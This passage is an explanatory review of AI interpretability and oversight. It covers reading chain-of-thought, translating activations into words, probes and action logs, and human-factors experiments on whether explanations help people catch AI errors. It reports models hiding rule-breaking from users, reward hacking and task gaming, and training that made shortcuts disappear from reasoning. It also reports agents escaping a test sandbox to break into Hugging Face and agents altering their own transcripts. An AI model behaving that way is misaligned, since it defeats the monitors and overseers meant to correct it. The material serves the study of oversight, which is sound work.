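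Anyone with a copy of the network can read all these numbers. Suppose one unit, or *neuron*, receives the values 1, 2 and 4 and has the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. It calculates 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4, which is 1.0. An engineer can check the sum without learning what 1.0 stands for or why the weights have those values. R5 backed away from obstacles because a programmer had written a rule for it, so anyone who read the rule knew the reason. A large network's answer comes from billions of sums like this one, none of which includes a reason for the answer.

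Having access to a model's internals is different from understanding them. People who use a commercial model through a website usually have neither, because the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open model has complete access, but the weights are unlabelled numbers.

Researchers disagree about how hard a model's internal numbers are to interpret. Many have thought single neurons too tangled to study because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue that short descriptions can capture what individual neurons do and predict when they will be active. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. They work for Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models. Even if they are right, describing every neuron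 would not by itself explain a model's answers, since each answer depends on the combined activity of many neurons.

### Why Anthropic's researchers changed course

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models produce their output, had full access to those models and spent years trying to explain them completely by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how those components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has turned towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and investigators had more urgent questions, such as why Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

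Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. The team found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. The agents people now supervise generally fit this description.

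Without a complete explanation, people have to rely on partial evidence, mainly from three sources.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | How to test whether it is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The task and everything the model has written so far | Text that precedes an answer or action | Change something that may affect the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
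| Translated activations | The numbers at one point in the computation | A description in words | Rebuild the numbers from the words, or alter the numbers and see whether the behaviour changes |
| Action logs | Commands, their results and messages | A record in order of time | Compare it with records that the agent cannot alter |

### Written reasoning

Most leading models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so this text can influence the answer. But much of the computation happens inside the model's layers and never becomes text.

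Written reasoning can reveal things that the answer leaves out. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a currency-conversion agent built from an official Google tutorial. When one of its tools returned an unexpected result, the model broke an explicit rule in its instructions and hid this from the user. Its written reasoning mentioned the rule, the option of refusing, and the concealment. A commenter on the post objected that the instructions were partly ambiguous, because they told the agent to have a tool generate code but not clearly to run it. This objection weakens the case as evidence of deliberate deception, but a user who read only the answer would still have missed what the model did.

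A model's written reasoning can also omit something that affected its answer. Researchers can look for such influences by changing the circumstances and watching what the model does. *Task gaming* means satisfying whoever or whatever grades the work instead of doing what the user wanted. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's task gaming depended on what the model had been led to believe about oversight, the grader's ability, and credit for partial success. If the model's reasoning never mentioned the grader, a reader could not tell from it that the grader mattered.

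An accident at Google shows how training can widen this gap. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, to the model's written reasoning as well. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

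According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 appeared in the reasoning and 11 did not. By the end there were 126, with 80 in the reasoning and 46 missing from it. Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the reasoning would have seen a fall of about 10%, although the total had risen by 26%. Someone who searched for suspicious words would have been even more reassured.

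A penalty can have this effect because training strengthens whatever scores higher. Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.6 on average, a shortcut scores 1, and mentioning the shortcut in the reasoning subtracts 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then scores 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still scores 1. Training can therefore remove the mention and leave the shortcut.

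This was one small run and not part of any model Google released. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause.

Written reasoning may become less informative even if developers never penalise it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when asked. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

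Despite these weaknesses, written reasoning is useful for catching problems. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running at the time, so this is the company's own estimate.

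### Translating activations into words

Reading the activations directly would avoid relying on what a model writes, if someone could translate them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic developed for this. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, V, learns to turn a list of activations, h, into a description in ordinary language. The other, R, sees only the description and learns to rebuild the list. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the difference

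‖h − R(V(h))‖²

If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information in them.

But the description may be wrong in places or leave out something important. Training rewards descriptions for helping R rebuild the numbers, not explicitly for being faithful. Suppose the information that decides an agent's next action accounts for 1% of the squared length of h and is independent of the rest. A description that omits it can still let R rebuild the other 99%. Training would also barely penalize an invented detail that hardly affects the rebuilt numbers.

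Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this. This is direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out a consideration that its internals represent. A further experiment is needed to determine whether the consideration changed the model's behaviour.

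They also tried the tool on a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, so they knew the right answer in advance. AI agents that used the tool were better at finding what was wrong with the model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

The strongest test is to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they gave it. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce.

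Goel and colleagues traced the wrong answers to the model's *attention*, which determines how much each part of the text influences the next step. Internal signals of harm and refusal combined to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal signal raised accuracy to 93% and restored roughly 58 of the 67 lost answers, which is good evidence that they had found the main cause. The explanation was still incomplete, even for such a simple task, because about nine answers were not recovered.

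Other tools produce single words or scores instead of descriptions. The *Jacobian lens*, also from Anthropic, estimates how activations in the middle of a model would affect its later output and lists the concepts they seem to represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy data had corrupted some of its readings. Their improved version discards the worst data and filters out spurious words. A user who saw the unfiltered list would have had no way to tell which words to ignore.

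A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to recognise one pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect this signal while the model is working. Probes need little enough compute to run all the time, but each one detects only the kind of behaviour its makers thought of.

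Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that translate their activations into text. According to Lindsey, this monitoring can catch problems that people reading the output would miss, but it is not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

A monitor can be useful without being reliable enough to replace other checks. To use invented figures, suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags half of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it flags 50 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so reviewers have to examine about 21 flags to find one real problem. Catching those 50 harmful actions is a clear gain if the monitor supplements other checks, but if it replaces them, the other 50 go through.

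### Logs of what an agent did

A log records the commands an agent issued, the results and any messages it exchanged. It is the easiest of these records to verify, because an investigator can compare it with files on a disk or the records of a server the agent contacted. But a log may not show why the agent acted and, like an approval request, it may name a script without showing what the script did.

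Logs are unreliable if the agent can edit them. After the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. As Henry reports, METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better forgeries it had missed. The investigators could not run the main model again to test their ideas about why it acted as it did.

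Developers can prevent much of this by having a separate program write the log where the agent cannot access it. That protects the record of actions, but it cannot make the agent's written reasons faithful.

The UK's AI Security Institute uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell, from all such evidence together, what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warned in its *Technical primer* (December 2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

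### Models simple enough to read

Developers could avoid the translation problem by using a model that people can read directly. Suppose a firm scores each payment by adding three points if the supplier's bank details have changed this month, two if the supplier is new, and one if the amount is over $10,000. The program holds any payment that scores four or more.

An employee can find a weakness in this model before it causes damage. She can see that a thief who changes a long-standing supplier's bank details and asks for $9,000 would score only three points, so the payment would go through. The employee also knows exactly why the program held or released each payment, because the points are the whole calculation.

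The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of columns with clear meanings, as in this example. Simple models do much worse than complicated ones at open-ended work, and nobody has written a table of points that can hold a conversation or repair a program. They also become unreadable if they grow too large. A person can follow any one branch of a decision tree with 10,000 branches but cannot keep the whole tree in mind.

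Researchers try to make existing language models more readable with a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of components that people can try to label. They can then put the rewritten activations back into the model and measure how well it still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The readable version had evidently lost much of what the model used. The estimate is two years old, and it concerns translating a finished model, so it does not measure how much performance would be lost by training a readable model from the start.

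A readable model could be worth some loss of accuracy if people caught more of its errors. Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time, and users reject 2% of its correct outputs and accept 80% of its wrong ones. Together, the model and its users are right 94.1% of the time. If a readable model is right only 92% of the time and users still reject 2% of its correct outputs, the combination does better only if the share of errors they accept falls from 80% to below about 51%.

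### What users and specialists can see today

The user of an AI agent can have a nearly complete record of its actions, along with its written plan and, in many products, its reasoning or a summary of it. She can check the actions against the files they changed. She should treat the reasoning as a lead to follow up, because even if it looks innocent, something it doesn't mention may have influenced the agent. The agent's internal states would be useless to her as raw numbers, and a translation into words would be another automated output whose accuracy she could not judge.

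A specialist with access to the model can do much more, such as repeating a task with one detail changed, or reading some of the activations and altering them to test a suspected cause. These methods can explain particular behaviours, but they take time. Goel and colleagues needed a full investigation to explain one habit of one model on two-choice questions, while an agent can run hundreds of commands in a session. Such work could help designers build a faithful display, but it could not ensure that a supervisor reads the display in time.

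Specialists are also beginning to delegate the work to AI agents. Lindsey reports early progress with agents that search for the components involved in a model's misbehaviour. The agents' findings need checking too, but a specialist who has seen many correct ones may be tempted to skip the check.

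## Whether seeing inside a system makes people catch its errors

Showing people how a system works can improve their understanding of it, the calibration of their trust, or their ability to catch its errors, while leaving the other outcomes unchanged or making them worse. Researchers have measured all three, often in the same experiment. Advocates of full visibility assume that people who see how a system works will understand it, that understanding will calibrate their trust, and that calibrated trust will help them catch errors.

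### Understanding, trusting and catching errors

A person understands a system if she can explain what it is doing or predict what it will do next. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings, and error-catching with rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which people used AI systems that sometimes gave false information. It separates doubting an answer, checking it, finding the error and rejecting the answer. A user may doubt an answer without checking it, check it without finding the error, or reject it without having found anything wrong. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured doubt or checking, so when reliance falls, it is often unclear whether people checked more or just became more suspicious.

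People can also understand more without trusting the system more. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs, and each pair used tablets to direct nine robots that moved objects across a room. The students said they understood their partner's intentions and actions best with the fullest of four displays, but they trusted the system most with a sparser one that showed information only around the edges of the screen.

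Another experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, used the simulated robot that carries soldiers' supplies. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its behaviour better when the display included the robot's own predictions. They also trusted it more. But their job was to watch for threats and keep track of the robot, not to correct its decisions. The results therefore support the claim that visibility improves understanding, but they don't show whether it helps people catch errors.

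### Supervising robots and unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested whether people caught errors. Each student played the operator of a group of unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a software agent recommended a plan, and the student decided whether to use it. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information that the student had, such as an intelligence report.

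Every student worked with three displays, based on the transparency levels of Chen and colleagues. The first showed only the plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added its predictions and how uncertain they were. With the fullest display, students were best at accepting the correct plans and rejecting the wrong ones. They trusted the agent more, and they did not take longer or report a higher workload.

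Stowers and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Students again did best with the most information, but this time they took longer to decide.

These are the most favourable results for transparency among the robot studies, and the way the agent failed helps to explain them. A student who knew that a road was closed could see from the agent's reasons, but not from the plan alone, that the agent had not taken the closure into account. But people also have plenty of reason to read the explanations of an agent that is wrong 37.5% of the time. An operator whose agent is wrong once in a thousand missions might not read them.

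In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues found that a little more information could undo the benefit of seeing an agent's reasoning. In two experiments, participants guided a three-vehicle convoy through a simulated landscape while doing other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended leaving the planned route, and some of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers showed different groups different amounts of its reasoning and counted how many wrong recommendations each group accepted.

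| What RoboLeader reported | Example | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendation only | Change route | More complacency |
| The reason as well | Dense fog ahead | Less complacency and better route choices |
| The reason and the age of the information | Dense fog ahead, 1 hour | About as much complacency as with no reason |

An operator who is told there is fog ahead can act on that, but an hour-old report of fog is harder to use because the fog may have since lifted or spread. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to leave the decision to the agent. Participants also reported more trust in the two conditions where they were more complacent, so a designer who relied only on trust ratings would have chosen one of the two worse displays.

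Participants in the first experiment had information only about their current route. Participants in the second also had information about the alternative, and RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency overall. People who had described themselves as less inclined to rely on automation did better than the others when they saw the reasons. The reasons seemed to worsen the performance of those more inclined to rely on it.

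*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) describes a simplified version of the same task with a very different result. Ninety people chose between two routes on 19 traffic maps, with no time limit and nothing else to do. A supposed AI recommended the alternative route each time and was right in 15 cases. In the other four, the map clearly showed that the obstruction was not on the original route. In half of the design, participants received a reason for the recommendation, such as an accident or snowfall.

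The median participant who saw reasons for the AI's recommendations followed 50% of the wrong ones, compared with 25% for those who saw no reasons. People who saw reasons also followed slightly fewer of the correct recommendations. If the two groups were about equal in size, the averages imply that people who saw no reasons chose the better route about 15 times out of 19, the same as someone who always followed the AI, while people who saw reasons chose it about 13 times.

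The reason gave the kind of obstruction, but the error was in its location, so reading that there had been an accident did not help anyone see that it was on a different road. It may also have drawn attention away from the map. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* also suggests that people follow a recommendation more readily when it comes with any plausible justification. In Wright's first experiment, participants were busy and knew little about their surroundings, so a short reason told them something useful, whereas the people with the traffic maps already had all the information they needed.

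The participants did not notice the effect on themselves. Those who saw reasons said they were less inclined to hand work over to an AI, scoring 3.17 on a five-point complacency questionnaire compared with 3.46 for the others. Across both groups, 88% denied trusting the AI blindly. Neither part of the questionnaire predicted how many wrong recommendations a person followed.

*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) compared a display of a robot's main conclusion about the user's goal with one that showed all its beliefs about that goal. Twenty-five people used a joystick to guide a robot arm that shelved groceries and sorted recycling. The robot guessed from the joystick movements which object the person wanted and helped steer towards it. If it guessed wrong, it pulled the arm the wrong way.

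One display drew a box around the object the robot had chosen. A fuller one drew a box around every candidate, with the percentage likelihood the robot assigned to each. Two spoken versions gave the same kinds of information. All four increased the share of time the robot spent pursuing the right object and reduced how often its guess changed. They did not differ significantly, so giving people all the candidates and their likelihoods had no clear benefit over giving them only the robot's choice. With 25 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

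In the sorting task, where the table was more cluttered, the single box raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. No other display raised trust significantly in either task. Just over half of participants preferred the full visual display for shelving, but only 16% did for sorting. One participant liked the percentages in the first task but said of the second, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

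A user of this robot knows which object she wants, so she can recognise a wrong guess as soon as she sees it. The robot's second and third guesses don't help her do this. A supervisor who doesn't already know the right answer might learn more from them, for instance that the robot was almost undecided between two objects. Belsare and colleagues did not test that case.

### When the workings of a prediction model are visible

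Participants in these robot studies saw only a reason or a guess from the model. A simple prediction model can be shown completely, so it is a better test of the effect of full visibility.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature, such as floor area or the number of bathrooms, by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts and could follow the whole calculation. Others saw only the features and the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features.

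People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output for a new apartment, so they understood it better. They did not follow its ordinary predictions more closely, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. One such apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added far too much for the bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the likely cause was too much information. People following the calculation may have paid less attention to how odd the apartment was, while people who saw only a surprisingly high price had little else to look at but the apartment. The finding is a problem for advocates of full visibility because the display was complete and accurate, and people had understood it.

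In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Each of the 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews were positive, judged whether book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could in principle correct the other's mistakes.

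People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations, which highlighted influential words or gave reasons for the answer, brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, which lowered the under-reliance rate but raised the over-reliance rate. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

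By 2021 there was good evidence that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance, and many researchers attributed this to mental shortcuts or excessive trust. Another possibility was that people had sensible reasons for reading the explanations or deciding not to.

### What a check costs

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the drawbacks of accepting the AI's answer. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Checking many of the explanations in earlier experiments was about as hard as doing the task.

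Five studies with 731 people tested this with mazes. A simulated AI told participants which exit a maze led to, and was sometimes wrong. In some conditions, it also showed the route it had supposedly found. Participants could check the route by looking for places where it crossed a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze.

As an invented example, suppose a participant earns 50 cents for a correct answer and thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time. If she accepts its answer, she expects to lose 0.2 × 50, or 10 cents. Checking the answer or solving the maze herself would catch any error but take effort. She does the easier of the two if avoiding that effort is worth less than 10 cents to her, and otherwise accepts the AI's answer.

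| Situation | Accept the answer | Solve the maze | Check the route | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, route drawn | 10 | 2 | 2 | Solve or check |
| Hard maze, answer only | 10 | 15 | not possible | Accept |
| Hard maze, route drawn | 10 | 15 | 3 | Check |
| Hard maze, route given as a long list of turns | 10 | 15 | 14 | Accept |
| Hard maze, answer only, double reward | 20 | 15 | not possible | Solve |

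The explanation makes no difference on the easy maze because she would have found the error anyway. On the hard maze, the drawn route changes her choice but the list of turns does not. A larger reward can have the same effect as a better explanation.

The experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues broadly followed this pattern. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard but made little difference when it was easy. They helped less when they were harder to use, and people relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake. In the last study, participants put a price on avoiding effort, which gave a separate measure of how useful they found each kind of explanation.

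The account can also explain why some explanations do harm. Under the earlier rule, f × d × L > c, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance of finding it, times the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of checking. A user can only act on her own estimate of f. An explanation may lower c, but a fluent or technical one may also lower her estimate of f by making the system seem competent. Rearranging the rule gives

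L > c / (f × d)

so the explanation encourages checking only if it reduces c by a larger factor than f × d.

In the third row of the table, the drawn route cuts the cost of finding an error from 15 cents to 3. But if the route also leads the participant to think the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, she expects to lose just 2.5 cents by accepting the answer. That is less than the 3 cents it costs to check, so she stops checking. An explanation that impresses her without making checking easier can only reduce checking.

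This suggests that seeing inside a system helps people catch its errors when it makes the system's work easier to check, but hinders them when it only makes the system look competent. Other experiments can test this hypothesis.

### Reasons and evidence from language models

Language models are a hard case for this hypothesis because they easily produce persuasive reasons. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) takes this as a sign that people treat length as a mark of expertise. Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge when to delegate by making it easy to see how the model's reasoning differed from their own.

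In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues first listened to 16 people think aloud while using a language model. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the model's help. They varied whether the model's answers were correct, whether they included an explanation, and whether they linked to sources.

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had also found. They also made people rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency. Blanchard and colleagues suggest this is because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it any easier to check.

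Inconsistencies are even easier to check for, since a reader can find them without consulting another source. But designers cannot rely on them to reveal errors, because a model can give wrong answers without contradicting itself, and better models may contradict themselves less often.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that participants in that experiment opened one or more of the source links only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from the sources looking credible. That could explain why people were more confident, but it does not easily explain why they accepted fewer wrong answers, because credible names should make a wrong answer more convincing. Perhaps people opened the links mainly when an answer looked doubtful, or a link's title was enough to make them doubt the answer.

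Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach in their experiment. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. A language model gave a verdict on each claim, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two pieces of evidence with a click, without leaving the page, and then chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

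| | Verdict and certainty only | With reasons for the verdict | With reasons for the model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

64% of participants opened both pieces of evidence for every claim, and only three people never opened any. This is far more checking than Kim and colleagues saw, which fits the idea that people check when it takes little effort. The two studies also differed in other ways. Fact-checking invites suspicion, and participants had been told that the evidence was reasonably reliable.

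The explanations led people to open less evidence but made no statistically significant difference to how many wrong verdicts they used. Some participants may have treated an explanation as a summary of the evidence, which would have saved them time without much harm. Others used it to find faults. One participant said, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

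Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enables people to evaluate an AI's output successfully. Their experiment cannot establish this because it had no comparison group without the evidence, which would have shown how many wrong verdicts people accept when they have nothing to check. Many participants wanted to know where the evidence came from, which the researchers had deliberately left out. Some took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable, which suggests that evidence, too, can persuade people by its appearance.

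With a more accurate model, the participants' caution would lead to a lot of unnecessary research. They declined about 64% of wrong verdicts but also about 27% of correct ones. At the same rates, with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would send about 25 correct verdicts out of every 100 for further research to catch three of the five wrong ones. Extra research does less harm than accepting a wrong verdict, but it would soon cause noticeable delays in a newsroom.

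People who trusted the model more were more likely to use its verdicts and said they relied less on the evidence. This supports the older view that trust drives reliance, although the correlation was moderate (0.43). The paper also reports that trust and use of the verdicts were negatively correlated within each of the three groups. The groups differed little in either measure, so this is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall, and one of the figures may be a mistake.

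In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a study from September 2026, Chu, Chen and colleagues had 22 clinicians each diagnose 40 patients with lung disease. The clinicians read each case for up to 90 seconds, then saw a conversational AI's diagnosis with an explanation in one of four formats. The AI made few errors in half of the blocks and more in the other half.

| Format | Accuracy | Average time (seconds) | Trust (1 to 5) |
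|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 | 3.02 |
| Text with highlighted evidence | 96.4% | 91.7 | 4.17 |

The format affected trust, time and mental effort, but had no significant effect on accuracy. Clinicians' trust was more than a point higher with the highlighted text than with the table, but they were about equally accurate with both.

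The study is weak evidence that the format of an explanation doesn't matter. The clinicians made only about 31 mistakes in 880 diagnoses, or between six and ten for each format, so there was hardly any room for one format to do better than another. They also chose from three possible answers, which clinicians don't have when real patients show overlapping symptoms. Every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explanations helped at all.

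The times are more informative. When the AI was less reliable, clinicians took 28 seconds longer with the decision tree but only six seconds longer with the table. Chu and colleagues think the clinicians may have spent the extra time verifying the AI's advice. If so, the table may have been quicker to check or given them less to check. The study did not record what they looked at.

### Whether cheaper checking explains the results

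Most of these findings can be sorted by whether the extra information made the system's actual errors easier to find.

| Experiment | Did the information make errors easier to find? | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, reasons and predictions | Yes, operators could compare them with what they knew | Better |
| Wright and colleagues, reason only, first experiment | Yes, for operators who knew little else | Better |
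| Wright and colleagues, reason and its age, first experiment | No, its meaning was unclear | About the same as with no reason |
| *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, kind of obstruction | No, the errors were in the location | Worse |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh, full calculation | Yes, in principle | Worse |
| Bansal, highlighted words and reasons | Hardly | Worse, with more correct answers accepted |
| Vasconcelos, route drawn on a hard maze | Yes | Better |
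| Kim, explanation | Hardly | Worse |
| Kim, sources | Yes, for those who opened them | Better |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons | Partly | No significant difference |
| Chu and colleagues, format | Unclear | No significant difference |

The hypothesis fits these results, but people who know that an explanation failed can easily decide afterwards that it was hard to check. Only Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied how hard it was to check the answer and predicted the result. The mazes they used also suit their account unusually well, because a drawn route is much easier to check than to find and contains everything needed to show that a wrong answer is wrong. A doctor who reads the reasons for a diagnosis may still need another test to find out whether it is right.

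The clearest exception is the apartment experiment. Participants who saw the calculation could easily have found the inflated charge for bathrooms, so checking had apparently become easier. But the display seems to have distracted them from the error. It does not seem to have made the model look more competent, since it did not make people follow the model's ordinary predictions more closely. Distraction may also explain the traffic map results, where people who saw reasons said they were less willing to delegate but then followed more wrong advice.

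The Greek teachers are another exception. Checking a suggested grade took them almost no effort, yet they left much of its error uncorrected. Some over-reliance must therefore have causes other than the effort of checking, such as anchoring.

The effort of checking explains only part of the results of the second experiment by Wright and colleagues. Operators who already had information about both routes had less to gain from the agent's reasons, so it makes sense that the reasons had little effect on average. But the effort of checking does not explain why people inclined to rely on automation seemed to do worse when they had the reasons. The same information may make checking easier for one person and reassure another. Consistent with this, people in the traffic experiment who had high expectations of the AI followed more wrong advice only if they saw reasons.

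A more serious limit is that nearly all of these systems failed often. The recommendations were wrong in 21% of cases on the traffic maps, 37.5% in the unmanned vehicle experiment and 50% in the fact-checking one. Suppose the maze AI were wrong only 1% of the time and the participant knew it. Accepting an answer would then lose her half a cent on average, so even the drawn route, at 3 cents, would no longer be worth checking. To keep her checking as the AI improved from 80% to 99% accuracy, designers would have to cut the effort of checking to a twentieth or make the loss from an error 20 times larger. A display that helps people catch errors in a laboratory could therefore stop helping in an office where the system is more accurate.

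These results also do not show how much of the benefit comes from seeing inside a system. The unmanned vehicle operators looked at the agent's reasons, but they caught its mistakes by comparing those reasons with information from elsewhere. The fact-checkers used documents that existed independently of the model. People can check a drawn route against the walls of a maze without knowing how the AI found it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues found in an experiment that descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people in three kinds of task, and such descriptions do not require seeing the AI's internal states.

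By contrast, the two displays that came closest to showing everything were disappointing. Showing the apartment model's full calculation made large errors harder to spot, and showing the robot's complete set of beliefs had no clear benefit over showing its best guess. Both systems were far simpler than a modern language model. A language model's written explanation may also misrepresent what produced its answer. A user can then check the explanation carefully, find nothing wrong with it and still miss the cause of an error, so it is safer to check the answer itself.

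Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with explanations produced after the fact and instead have qualified experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They think people can reasonably rely on a system that performs consistently and whose outputs they can verify, even if they don't understand how it works. They still think studying a model's internals is useful, mainly to developers and scientists.

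Their proposal fits the evidence on explanations better than a general call for transparency does. But an expert's tests measure how often a system is right across many cases under test conditions. A clinician treating one patient still has to decide whether the system is wrong in this case. To do that, she needs something she can check in the time she has, such as a scan, a laboratory result or the passage in the patient's history that the diagnosis depends on.

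## Other ways to keep people able to intervene

A clinician who has a scan to check still has to think to check it, read it properly and be able to act on what she finds. Trainers, designers and employers have ways to help with each step, most of which do not involve seeing inside the system. Other designs are meant to limit the damage when people miss errors.

### Staged failures and stated confidence

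If people trust a system too much because they have never seen it fail, trainers can let them see it fail during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*) tested this with 24 engineering students. The students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with an aid that raised alarms and named faults. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. Everyone then worked a 100-minute session in which the aid got nine faults right before it missed one.

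| Event in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had seen missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

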